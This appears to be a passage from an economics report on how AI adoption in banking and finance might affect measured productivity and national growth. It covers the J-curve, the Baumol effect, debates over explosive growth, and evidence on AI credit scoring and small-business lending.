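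The claims office example shows how this distorts the figures. Two of the ten employees spend six months redesigning how the office works, so the office settles 800 claims a week instead of 1,000. When the new system is ready, all ten work on claims again and settle 1,300 a week. The last column values the redesign at the output the office gave up to do it.

| | Claims a week | Value added in the statistics | Measured output per hour | Output per hour, counting the redesign |
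|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | $40,000 | $100 | $100 |
| During the redesign | 800 | $32,000 | $80 | $100 |
| Afterwards | 1,300 | $52,000 | $130 | $130 |

Productivity stayed level and then rose by 30%, but official figures would show it falling by 20% and then rising by about 63%. On a graph, the measured path dips before it climbs, roughly like a letter J.

After accounting for uncounted investment connected with computers and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures.

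Optimists can therefore reply that the same theory predicts weak productivity figures now and a strong rise later. Their favourite precedent is electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and changed little else. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory floor to suit the work. More recently, US manufacturers that adopted earlier forms of AI lost productivity before they gained it.

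Uncounted investment in reorganisation is a plausible reason why gains in finance don't show up in national growth, but it cannot account for much of the shortfall. It makes measured growth too low only while it is rising relative to output. If banks raised the share of staff time spent on reorganisation from zero to 3% over three years, measured growth would be too low by about 1 percentage point a year in the industry and 0.08 points nationally. If the share then stayed at 3%, measured growth would be accurate again, although the measured level of output would still be too low.

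The theory also fits almost any weak figure, so supporting it requires separate evidence that firms are reorganising. The median firm in the Duke survey spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025. That excludes staff time, but a firm with 118 employees that spends so little is probably not rebuilding its business. Many firms may therefore be at the very start of the curve, in which case the later rise is further away than optimists hope.

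### Where the former bank employees go

When a bank does the same business with fewer people, national output rises only if those people produce something elsewhere. In the claims office, AI frees 80 hours of work a week, the hours of two employees. If those two stay unemployed, the office settles the same number of claims and GDP does not rise. National output per hour still rises, because the same output takes fewer hours. If the two find jobs in which they produce $60 an hour, national output rises by $4,800 a week, which is 12% of the office's value added, about half the 25% rise in its productivity.

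If all of US finance did its current business with 10% fewer employees, about 670,000 people would be free to work elsewhere, equal to 0.4% of US payroll jobs. If they all moved into jobs of average productivity, GDP would rise by about 0.4%. Hulten's theorem would put the gain at 0.9%, which is the 11% rise in finance's output per worker multiplied by its 8% share of GDP. This figure is higher because it assumes that the industry would also need 10% fewer buildings and computers, and that everything it freed up would produce as much value elsewhere as in finance.

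#### How easily people move

People who lose a job often end up in a worse one. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms suffered long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year. If pay roughly follows what people produce, the country loses a similar share of their output. The study covers the 1970s and 1980s, and former bank employees may do better because many have degrees and general office skills. The loss would also be smaller if banks shrank by hiring fewer people, because graduates who start in another industry have no banking experience to lose.

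Workers displaced by AI may not be suited to the jobs that need filling. According to Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), AI and robots can most readily replace workers in industries with younger workforces, such as finance. Health care and farming employ many people and have older workforces, but are harder to automate. Hospitals will need to replace retiring employees while banks need fewer staff. A claims clerk could move into hospital administration fairly quickly but would need years of training to become a nurse.

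Economists who are optimistic about new jobs point to how often they have appeared before. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that people will spend more of their income on services in which the human provider is part of the value. The article compares this shift with the move of 40% of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices. That precedent is encouraging about where workers end up but less encouraging about how quickly they get there, because the move took most of the twentieth century.

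The Carnegie Endowment (2026) breaks the pessimistic case into three premises: AI will soon be able to do most white-collar tasks, employers will replace large numbers of people with it, and too few new jobs will appear. If banks replaced many workers with AI but enough new jobs appeared, national output would rise. Evidence from banks alone cannot show whether enough jobs will appear, because that depends on the whole economy.

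GDP can grow fast despite high unemployment if AI adds enough output. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute, nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs is unemployed by 2030, yet the economy grows by 15% a year. A bank that uses AI only to do its existing business with fewer people doesn't add to output.

### Cheaper services for other industries

Cheaper financial services can also help the rest of the economy. If a builder spends 3% of its costs on insurance and banking, and AI cuts the price of those services by 10%, the builder's costs fall by 0.3%. Competition would lead builders to pass some of this saving on to home buyers. The saving is tiny for one builder, but nearly every firm uses a bank and an insurer.

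When a bank and an insurer pass on their productivity gains by charging a builder less, they spread the original gain more widely but do not create a second one. A forecaster who has multiplied finance's value-added gain by the sector's share of GDP has already counted the builder's saving, so adding it separately would count it twice. Further gains would have to come from what the builder does next, such as building more houses because each one is cheaper to build.

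Uneven gains can still raise output across the economy. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, a BIS working paper by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, models AI as a permanent rise in productivity that differs by industry. In the model, output, consumption and investment all increase significantly in the short and long run. The paper assumes these productivity gains occur, so it provides evidence about how they spread but not about whether banks will achieve them.

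### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol described the Baumol effect in the 1960s. A haircut takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, but hairdressers' pay has risen along with everyone else's, so a haircut costs more relative to manufactured goods. If people keep having their hair cut, more of their spending goes to an industry with little productivity growth.

The size of the effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in relative prices. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in an industry's relative price leads customers to buy about 0.5% more of its output relative to everything else. With an elasticity of 2, they buy about 2% more.

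Suppose the highly exposed industries receive 25% of all spending, their productivity grows 5% a year, and productivity in all other industries does not grow at all. At first, the exposed group adds 5% × 25% = 1.25 percentage points a year to national growth. Workers can change industries freely, so pay is the same everywhere and prices fall in line with productivity. With an elasticity of 0.5, the next ten years go as follows:

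- The group's productivity rises by a factor of 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63, so its relative price falls to 1 ÷ 1.63 = 0.61 of its old level.
- Customers buy 1.63^0.5 = 1.28 times as much from it, relative to everything else.
- Relative spending on it changes by a factor of 0.61 × 1.28 = 0.78.
- The group used to receive $25 for every $75 spent elsewhere. It now receives $19.60, which is 21% of the total.
- Its contribution to national growth falls to 5% × 21%, or about 1.0 point a year.

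In general, if the group starts with a share *s*, its productivity rises by a factor *g*, and the elasticity is *σ*:

*New share = s × g^(σ − 1) ÷ [s × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − s]*

The table gives the results for three elasticities. The last column assumes that no workers or capital can change industries.

| Elasticity | Group's share of spending after ten years | Its contribution to growth by then, points a year | Rise in national output over the decade | The same rise with no movement between industries |
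|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 1.0 | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 25% | 1.25 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 35% | 1.8 | 15.7% | 14.3% |

With an elasticity of 1, customers buy just enough extra to keep the group's share of spending constant. If the elasticity is 2, that share rises and the group adds more to growth each year, which is the opposite of a Baumol effect.

In the first row, national output rises by 11.8% instead of 13.0%. The loss is modest because ten years is a short time for shares to change. If the same trends continued for fifty years, the group's share would fall to 9% and its contribution to 0.45 points.

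The Baumol effect is much stronger when productivity grows faster. At 20% a year, roughly the rate in US computer manufacturing during the 1990s boom, a group with an elasticity of 0.5 would shrink from 25% of spending to 12% in ten years. Its contribution to annual national growth would fall from 5 points to 2.4. But a gain of 14.4% over ten years, the top of the range from the OECD's inputs, would reduce the group's share only from 25% to 23.8%. For finance alone, the share would fall from 8% to about 7.5%. The effect is therefore a serious objection to forecasts of very large gains in a few industries, but a weak one to modest forecasts.

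#### The OECD's results

These results fit the 2026 finding by Filippucci and colleagues that the Baumol effect stays small if either demand is responsive or workers and capital can move freely. In the first row of the table, movement between industries roughly halves the loss.

Worker movement between industries helps national growth, even though the Baumol effect involves workers leaving fast-growing industries for slow ones. Filippucci and colleagues explain that when workers cannot leave, prices in the fast-growing industries fall more steeply, which lowers national growth by more than the extra workers in those industries raise it.

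The OECD's 2024 work was more cautious. Its two main scenarios without a severe Baumol effect assumed that demand was fairly responsive to prices and that resources could move freely between industries. The other three assumed that demand was very unresponsive and that resources could not move at all. Filippucci and colleagues warned that demand for knowledge-intensive services such as finance could become saturated.

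The 2024 and 2026 results do not contradict each other, because the pessimistic scenarios assume both that customers buy little more banking when its price falls and that workers do not move to other industries. The actual outcome is probably in between, since the first assumption may hold, but workers do leave banks for other industries, and over ten years many would.

### The dispute over bottlenecks

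Economists apply the same reasoning to tasks. A mortgage may require a credit check, a valuation, legal work and a signature. If AI does everything in seconds except the valuation, which requires someone to visit the house, the loan still takes as long as the valuation. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo calls such work *bottleneck* work, meaning that output cannot keep growing unless more of it gets done or it becomes infinitely valuable. Economists disagree about whether bottlenecks would hold back growth even if AI became extremely capable.

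In a 2026 article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In one of his illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. GDP rises by only 19% over a few decades, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Spread over twenty years, that gain would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to GDP growth.

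Jones does not think weak links will limit growth forever. US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, and he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all of the weak links. He finished the article before going on leave to work for Anthropic.

#### Moll and Imas against double-digit growth

Some people in the AI industry expect far faster growth, and soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer that this is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively. They also accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, because once machines can replace workers, a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra machines can produce.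 But they argue that five assumptions must all hold in practice:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, instead of on personal services, scarce physical goods and other things that still need human work.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much economic value.
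- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows 16.6% a year. Many people who would accept a forecast of 15% annual growth might hesitate to say they expect to be about eight times as rich in 15 years.

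Their baseline, which they do not call a forecast, is growth of 4% to 5% a year. That is 2 to 3 percentage points above the current rate, an increase about twice the OECD's highest estimate of what AI will add. It is therefore possible to doubt explosive growth and still have very high expectations of AI. Finance alone could not supply this increase. It makes up 8% of GDP, so its productivity would have to rise about 31% a year to add 2.5 points to national growth.

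Moll and Andrew Ho have bet $240,000 on the argument against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll and Ho lose if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak so that a rebound from a recession does not count. The odds imply a 20% chance of such a year. Moll would win whether growth was 2% or 10%, so he could win even if AI changed the economy enormously.

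#### The best reply

The strongest published case against the bottleneck argument is *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), which predates Moll and Imas's article. The paper uses GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI. GATE assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, close to the weak case in the table above. Even so, world growth in this model may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks.

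Growth is so fast because AI labour can multiply. Nobody can double the number of human workers in a few years, but investors can build more chips, and the extra output pays for still more. Human workers can then concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. In the table above, by contrast, productivity in the exposed industries rises at a fixed rate, and the extra output does not feed back into further growth.

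Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles to the model. They assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three obstacles, growth in the model was still 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that their model's specific figures are not credible. The default version predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, many times the actual amount. The model leaves out the time firms need to adopt a technology and the robots physical work would require, but it also leaves out TFP growth, which would make output rise faster.

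The reply weakens one part of Moll and Imas's argument. GATE produces very fast growth without any general improvement in technology, so such growth may not require explosive progress in research. Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), similarly concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, and that automating research would speed up the change.

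In other recent theoretical models, bottlenecks also slow growth, but fast automation could overcome them. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the Baumol effect even when tasks are poor substitutes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about speed. If firms took thirty years to automate 40% of tasks, the very fast growth in the GATE model would come too late for Moll to lose the bet. Evidence from banks supports Moll and Imas on this point, since about half of those in KPMG's June 2026 survey were still only testing AI agents.

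### Who would buy the output?

The BIS is now researching Moll and Imas's third assumption, that somebody buys the extra output. Automation moves income from employees to the owners of capital, who spend a smaller share of it. If consumer spending grows more slowly than the economy's capacity to produce, firms may expect too few customers to justify automating the next task. Productivity then stops rising, even though the technology could raise it further. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) calls this a demand bottleneck.

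Suppose employees receive 60% of national income and spend 90% of it, while owners receive 40% and spend 50% of it. Consumer spending is then 74% of national income. If labour's share fell to 45%, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, and spending habits stayed the same, consumer spending would fall to 68% of national income. National income would then have to grow by almost 9% for consumers to buy as much as before.

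In that scenario GDP is about 32% higher than it would have been without AI, so consumption would still be more than a fifth higher. But consumption would grow more slowly than output, and in practice investment, such as more data centres, would have to absorb the difference. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that large-scale automation raises investment's share of output, which could deprive AI innovation of the returns it needs from consumers. The BIS annual report's simulations draw on this research, so the two publications are not independent support for the idea.

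A shortage of demand is more likely to slow growth than to reverse it. Imas examined several models in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and found that output would shrink only under unrealistically extreme conditions. Under milder assumptions, job losses could still push growth from AI towards the low end of current forecasts, though government policy could counteract this. Job losses in finance alone would barely reduce national demand, because a tenth of the industry's jobs is only about 0.4% of all US jobs.

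## Could AI in finance raise growth through better lending?

Finance may matter more for growth than its 8% share of US GDP implies, because lenders and investors decide which firms in other industries get money to expand. If AI helped them choose better, productivity could rise in factories and software firms even if bank employees worked no faster and banking services got no cheaper.

Suppose a bank has $1 million to lend and two applicants. An established wholesaler, which can offer its warehouse as security, would use the money to produce an extra $60,000 a year. A three-year-old manufacturer with no property would produce an extra $150,000. A bank that cannot judge the manufacturer will lend to the wholesaler. Lending to the manufacturer instead would raise GDP by $90,000 a year, and most of that would appear in the statistics for manufacturing, not banking.

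Task-based forecasts leave this out. They count the hours a loan officer saves on a credit report but not whether the decision improves, and Hulten's theorem assumes that capital already works where it is worth most. A simple formula gives a sense of the possible size:

*Rise in GDP = capital moved to better uses, as a share of GDP × difference in annual return*

If lenders moved capital worth 5% of GDP to uses that return 5 percentage points more, GDP would rise by 0.25%, or about 0.025 points a year over a decade. Adding 0.5 points a year over the same period would require moving capital worth half of GDP to uses that return 10 points more. US banks' commercial and industrial loans equal only about a tenth of GDP, so banks could not do this alone. This calculation leaves out later effects. A firm that gets its first loan might grow for decades or force its competitors to improve.

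Better lending could probably raise growth more in poorer countries. Hsieh and Klenow's *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009) estimated that allocating capital and labour as efficiently as the United States does would raise manufacturing TFP by 30% to 50% in China and 40% to 60% in India. Credit is only one of many causes of this misallocation, and the United States, as the benchmark, has less to gain.

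### What lenders know about borrowers

*Hard information* is anything a bank can record in a standard form and compare across borrowers, such as credit scores, tax returns and company accounts. *Soft information* is what a loan officer learns from dealing with a business, such as how the owner handled a bad year or whether a big local customer is about to close. AI is most obviously useful for hard information, because there is a lot of it and computers can read it.

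AI can make loan screening cheaper. First Internet Bank of Indiana used AI agents to cut compliance reviews for government-backed small-business loans from 8–10 hours to under one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). If an hour of this work costs $60, the bank saves about $470 per application. That is more than 2% of a $20,000 loan but only 0.05% of a $1 million loan, so cheaper screening matters most for small borrowers. The saving makes more small loans worth offering, but it doesn't help the bank choose between them, because a compliance review doesn't determine whether a business is a good one.

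AI could also predict defaults more accurately, including for borrowers with thin records. A young firm may have no audited accounts but two years of invoices and card payments, which a model can use to estimate risk. After the bank lends, the same data can reveal falling sales months before the annual accounts do. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, is optimistic that AI can expand access to credit, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman*.

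Small firms could find it harder to borrow if banks lend more where hard information is plentiful and less to borrowers whom only a loan officer can assess.

### The San Francisco Fed study

Some US evidence fits that concern. In *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending* (2026), Mark Spiegel and three co-authors at the San Francisco Fed compared banks that use AI heavily with banks that use it less. They measured AI use by the share of a bank's online job ads that asked for AI skills, and matched this with the financial reports that banks file with regulators. According to Nordqvist's *Bank AI use was linked to a smaller share of small-business lending* (2026), the data run from 2021 to 2025 and cover 1,006 banks with more than 87% of US banking assets.

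Large banks advertised for AI skills far more often than small banks. By the end of 2025, AI jobs made up 8.86% of job advertisements at banks with more than $100 billion in assets, 4.48% at medium-sized banks and 1.15% at banks with less than $10 billion. Most small banks (84%) had never advertised an AI job.

| | Banks with above-average AI use | Banks with below-average AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business and farm loans, share of lending, all banks | 12% | 21% |
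| The same share, small banks only | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| Return on assets | about 0.38 points higher | |
| Share of problem loans | slightly higher | |

The lending gap also appears within each bank size group, so bank size alone doesn't explain it. The difference in returns is large compared with the little over 1% of assets that US banks typically earn a year. Spiegel and colleagues suggest that AI helps banks process hard data and manage complicated loans, and that these banks then make fewer of the small-business loans that depend on personal relationships.

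#### What the study can show about cause

The study shows a pattern, but AI may not have caused it. Nordqvist points out that banks with complex loan books may have more reason to invest in AI. Such banks might have lent less to small firms, earned more and had more problem loans even without AI. Counting job advertisements also misses banks that buy AI from a software company, which small banks are the most likely to do.

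The share of a bank's lending that goes to small businesses can also fall without the bank lending them less. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans, including $21 million to small businesses, and AI helps it add $75 million in loans to large companies. The small-business share falls from 21% to 12%, the same as the gap in the study, but the bank still has $21 million in loans to small businesses.

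The higher share of problem loans is also hard to interpret. More accurate predictions should reduce losses on a given type of loan. But a bank that trusts its predictions may lend to riskier borrowers and charge them more, which would raise both its profits and its share of problem loans.

#### Young firms

If AI does draw banks away from relationship lending, young firms could lose the most, because they have short records and little property to offer as security. That could slow growth. Midrigan and Xu's *Finance and Misallocation* (2014) found that poor access to finance caused fairly small losses by misallocating capital among existing producers, and potentially larger losses by keeping firms from starting or adopting better technology.

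The San Francisco Fed's results cannot establish what is happening to young firms, because US regulatory reports classify small-business loans by loan size and do not record the borrower's age. The reports count a loan to a thirty-year-old dental practice the same way as a loan to a start-up. Many start-ups also rely on founders' savings or outside investors, so changes in bank lending affect only some of them.

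### Evidence of wider access and fewer defaults

The most favourable results come from *The Transformative Role of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Banking* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 4.5 million loans from a large state-owned Chinese bank between 2015 and 2023. In July 2019, after a government plan to promote financial technology, the bank replaced human credit ratings with a simple statistical model. In October 2020 it moved to neural networks, which can find more complicated patterns, and added data such as tax invoices and online transactions.

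The economists compared the change in outcomes for small and medium-sized firms with the change for large firms, whose finances were already easy to check. Default rates at the smaller firms fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 29.6%, relative to large firms. The share of smaller firms that the bank could not rate fell by 2.4 points, or 40.1%. First-time borrowers and firms without formal accounts benefited most, and the interest rate gap between small and large firms narrowed.

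A bank can charge less for loans when fewer of them default. The percentages imply that about 9.1% of the smaller firms' loans would have defaulted without the change, compared with 6.4% after it. If the bank pays 4% for its funds and recovers nothing from a default, it must charge about 14.4% on a one-year loan to break even at the higher default rate and 11.1% at the lower one. Some businesses would borrow at 11% but not at 14%. Real banks recover part of what they lend, so the actual difference in rates would be smaller.

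Chen and colleagues checked that the small and large firms had followed similar trends beforehand and that local support programmes did not explain the results. But China let many small firms postpone loan payments during the pandemic, which could have reduced their recorded defaults. The bank was also replacing human judgement with its first statistical ratings, while US lenders have used credit scores for decades. Data was also important. The first model cut unrated loans by 1.6 points, and the total reached 3.6 points once the bank added the new data and better models. A US bank that buys a better model but has no new data should therefore expect a smaller gain.

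#### American banks and distant borrowers

A US Census Bureau working paper, *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025), also finds wider access to credit. Banks that made more use of AI lent significantly more to distant small firms, about which they had little soft information. The effect was larger in counties where credit was scarce. Cloud systems and other software had no similar effect. Distant borrowers also defaulted less often at banks that used more AI, although distant lending has been a sign of reckless banking in past booms.

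This is compatible with the San Francisco Fed's finding, because a bank can lend more to distant small firms while its other lending grows even faster. The two studies also measure AI differently and cover different years, and the Census data stop in 2022.

The current version of the paper, from September 2026, reports that banks with more AI charged distant borrowers higher interest rates. An earlier version reported lower rates and described AI's effect on lending as probably causal, a claim missing from the new abstract. The earlier version also estimated that 43% of banks used AI in 2019, while the current one gives an average of 11% for 2017 to 2022. Revisions this large justify only moderate confidence in the results. If the higher rates are real, AI may widen access to credit while banks keep much of the benefit.

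#### Italian banks before and during the pandemic

The allocation channel works only if credit moves towards firms that use it well, and the best evidence on this comes from Italy. *How artificial intelligence reshapes the effects of relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi) compares banks that had invested in AI for credit scoring with banks that had not. When a firm's earnings rose by €0.8 million, quarterly growth in its term loans rose by 1.0% at banks with AI and 0.4% at the others. The interest rate on those loans fell by 0.35 percentage points at banks with AI and 0.13 points at the others.

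Lending that follows earnings should usually move money to more productive firms. But high earnings can also come from weak competition, and a promising young firm may be making losses, so tying loans to earnings is only part of what is needed for better lending to raise growth.

In normal times, long-standing customers got better terms from banks with AI. When Covid-19 struck, banks without AI lent more to these customers and charged them less, while banks with AI gave them no extra protection. Firms with longer lender relationships invested more during the crisis, and the difference was equal to 24% of a firm's assets if none of its lenders used AI and 15% if all of them did. Some firms that relationship banks rescue would have recovered and others would not, so the effect on long-run productivity could be positive or negative.

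#### Models can misjudge risk

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender. The lender's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Including race and gender in the model would have corrected the errors, but lenders exclude both to comply with fair-lending law. AI can therefore process more data than a loan officer and still misallocate some credit.

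People can catch some errors. *The Value of Man in "AI + Man"*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, describes a Chinese fintech company that runs every small-business application through an AI model but also employs loan officers. Keeping the officers preserves soft information, which is hard to quantify, but gives up part of the cost saving.

### Does better finance raise growth?

This evidence concerns loans and doesn't measure national growth. Much older research compares countries. King and Levine's *Finance and Growth* (1993) found that, among 80 countries from 1960 to 1989, those with larger financial systems at the start tended to grow faster over the following decades. King and Levine argued that good financial systems pick out and fund the most promising entrepreneurs. But finance may also expand because people expect growth.

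Rajan and Zingales dealt with part of this problem in *Financial Dependence and Growth* (1998) by comparing industries within countries. Drug makers need a lot of outside money, while tobacco companies can mostly fund themselves. If finance helps growth, a good financial system should help drug makers more. They found this pattern across 41 countries during the 1980s. In countries with well-developed financial systems, an industry that depended heavily on outside money grew roughly 1 percentage point a year faster than one that did not. Finance also increased the number of establishments more than their average size, which again suggests that new firms are important.

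Later studies found that this benefit has a limit. In *Too Much Finance?* (2015), Arcand, Berkes and Panizza estimated that more credit begins to reduce growth once lending to households and firms reaches about 100% of GDP. Cecchetti and Kharroubi found a similar threshold in *Reassessing the Impact of Finance on Growth* (2012). They also found that increasing finance's share of jobs begins to reduce growth at somewhere between 3% and 4%. One explanation is that finance attracts skilled people whom other industries need. The United States is past the credit threshold on broad measures and at about the jobs threshold, with 4% of its jobs in finance.

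William Cline, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, argued that these turning points could be a statistical illusion. Rich countries tend to grow more slowly than poorer ones that are catching up, and they have more of almost everything. Cline showed that the same method implies a country can have too many doctors or telephones. The exact thresholds are therefore doubtful, but there is still little evidence that a rich country would grow faster just from having more credit.

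The effect of lending on growth also depends on who borrows. *Who Gets the Credit?* (Beck, Büyükkarabacak and colleagues, 2012) found that lending to businesses was associated with growth, while lending to households was not. If AI mainly makes mortgages and personal loans cheaper to approve, families may benefit with little effect on productivity. The argument for growth depends on AI helping banks choose business borrowers better, and perhaps on banks needing fewer of the skilled people whom other industries want.

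Banks may also speed up AI's effects elsewhere by choosing which firms to lend to. According to GlobeSt's *AI exposure emerges as factor in bank lending decisions* (2026), a Federal Reserve survey covering late 2025 found that a moderate net share of banks were more likely to approve loans to firms that benefit from AI, and a majority were less likely to lend to firms that automation would harm. This could move capital to growing businesses sooner if banks are right about which firms will gain.

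### When lenders make the same mistake

If many banks use similar models, they may all be wrong about the same borrowers. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10% of sound businesses. If their errors are unrelated, all three would reject only 0.1% of sound businesses, but if they use the same model and data, all three would reject the same 10%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes this problem and explores ways to build several accurate models whose errors overlap less.

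Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm raises the risk that the same people are shut out everywhere, and conclude that critics have exaggerated the harm. Lenders' errors were already related, since most US lenders use the same few credit scores.

The greater danger for growth is that banks all approve the same kinds of bad loans. Before 2008, banks, investors and rating agencies believed that US house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. A widely used AI model could spread a similar error without anyone noticing that banks had stopped making independent judgements.

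In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, Li (2026) found that the order in which AI borrowers saw their options affected how much debt they took on, even though the order contained no useful information. The borrowers could take on more debt, sell assets to repay debt, or do nothing. When every borrower saw the option to borrow first, the market ended with 58% more debt than when repayment came first, and a simulated fall in prices caused about four times the losses. Equal numbers of borrowers ran on each of three AI models, but one model made 86% of the purchases on credit, so using several models did not guarantee varied decisions. The models were small and the market was artificial, so the result shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is likely to be.

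The type of AI also matters for financial stability. In simulations from *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), agents that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict.

There is little direct evidence that AI has made real banks make similar mistakes at the same time. Kikuchi describes US banks as "algorithmically coupled" because a bank's profits tended to be higher when similar-sized banks had adopted AI. But Kikuchi did not observe the banks' models or errors, and similar-sized banks often share customers and exposure to interest rates, which could also explain the pattern.

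Even a small rise in the risk of a financial crisis could cancel modest gains from AI. Cerra and Saxena's *Growth Dynamics* (2008) found that output stays below its earlier trend long after a crisis. Suppose a crisis leaves GDP permanently 5% lower, and banks' use of the same AI models raises the chance of one from 3% to 4% a year. Expected growth would fall by 1 percentage point × 5% = 0.05 percentage points a year, about the same as the low end of the direct gain from finance under the OECD's inputs. If AI instead helped banks spot bad loans early and lowered the chance of a crisis by the same amount, expected growth would rise by 0.05 points.
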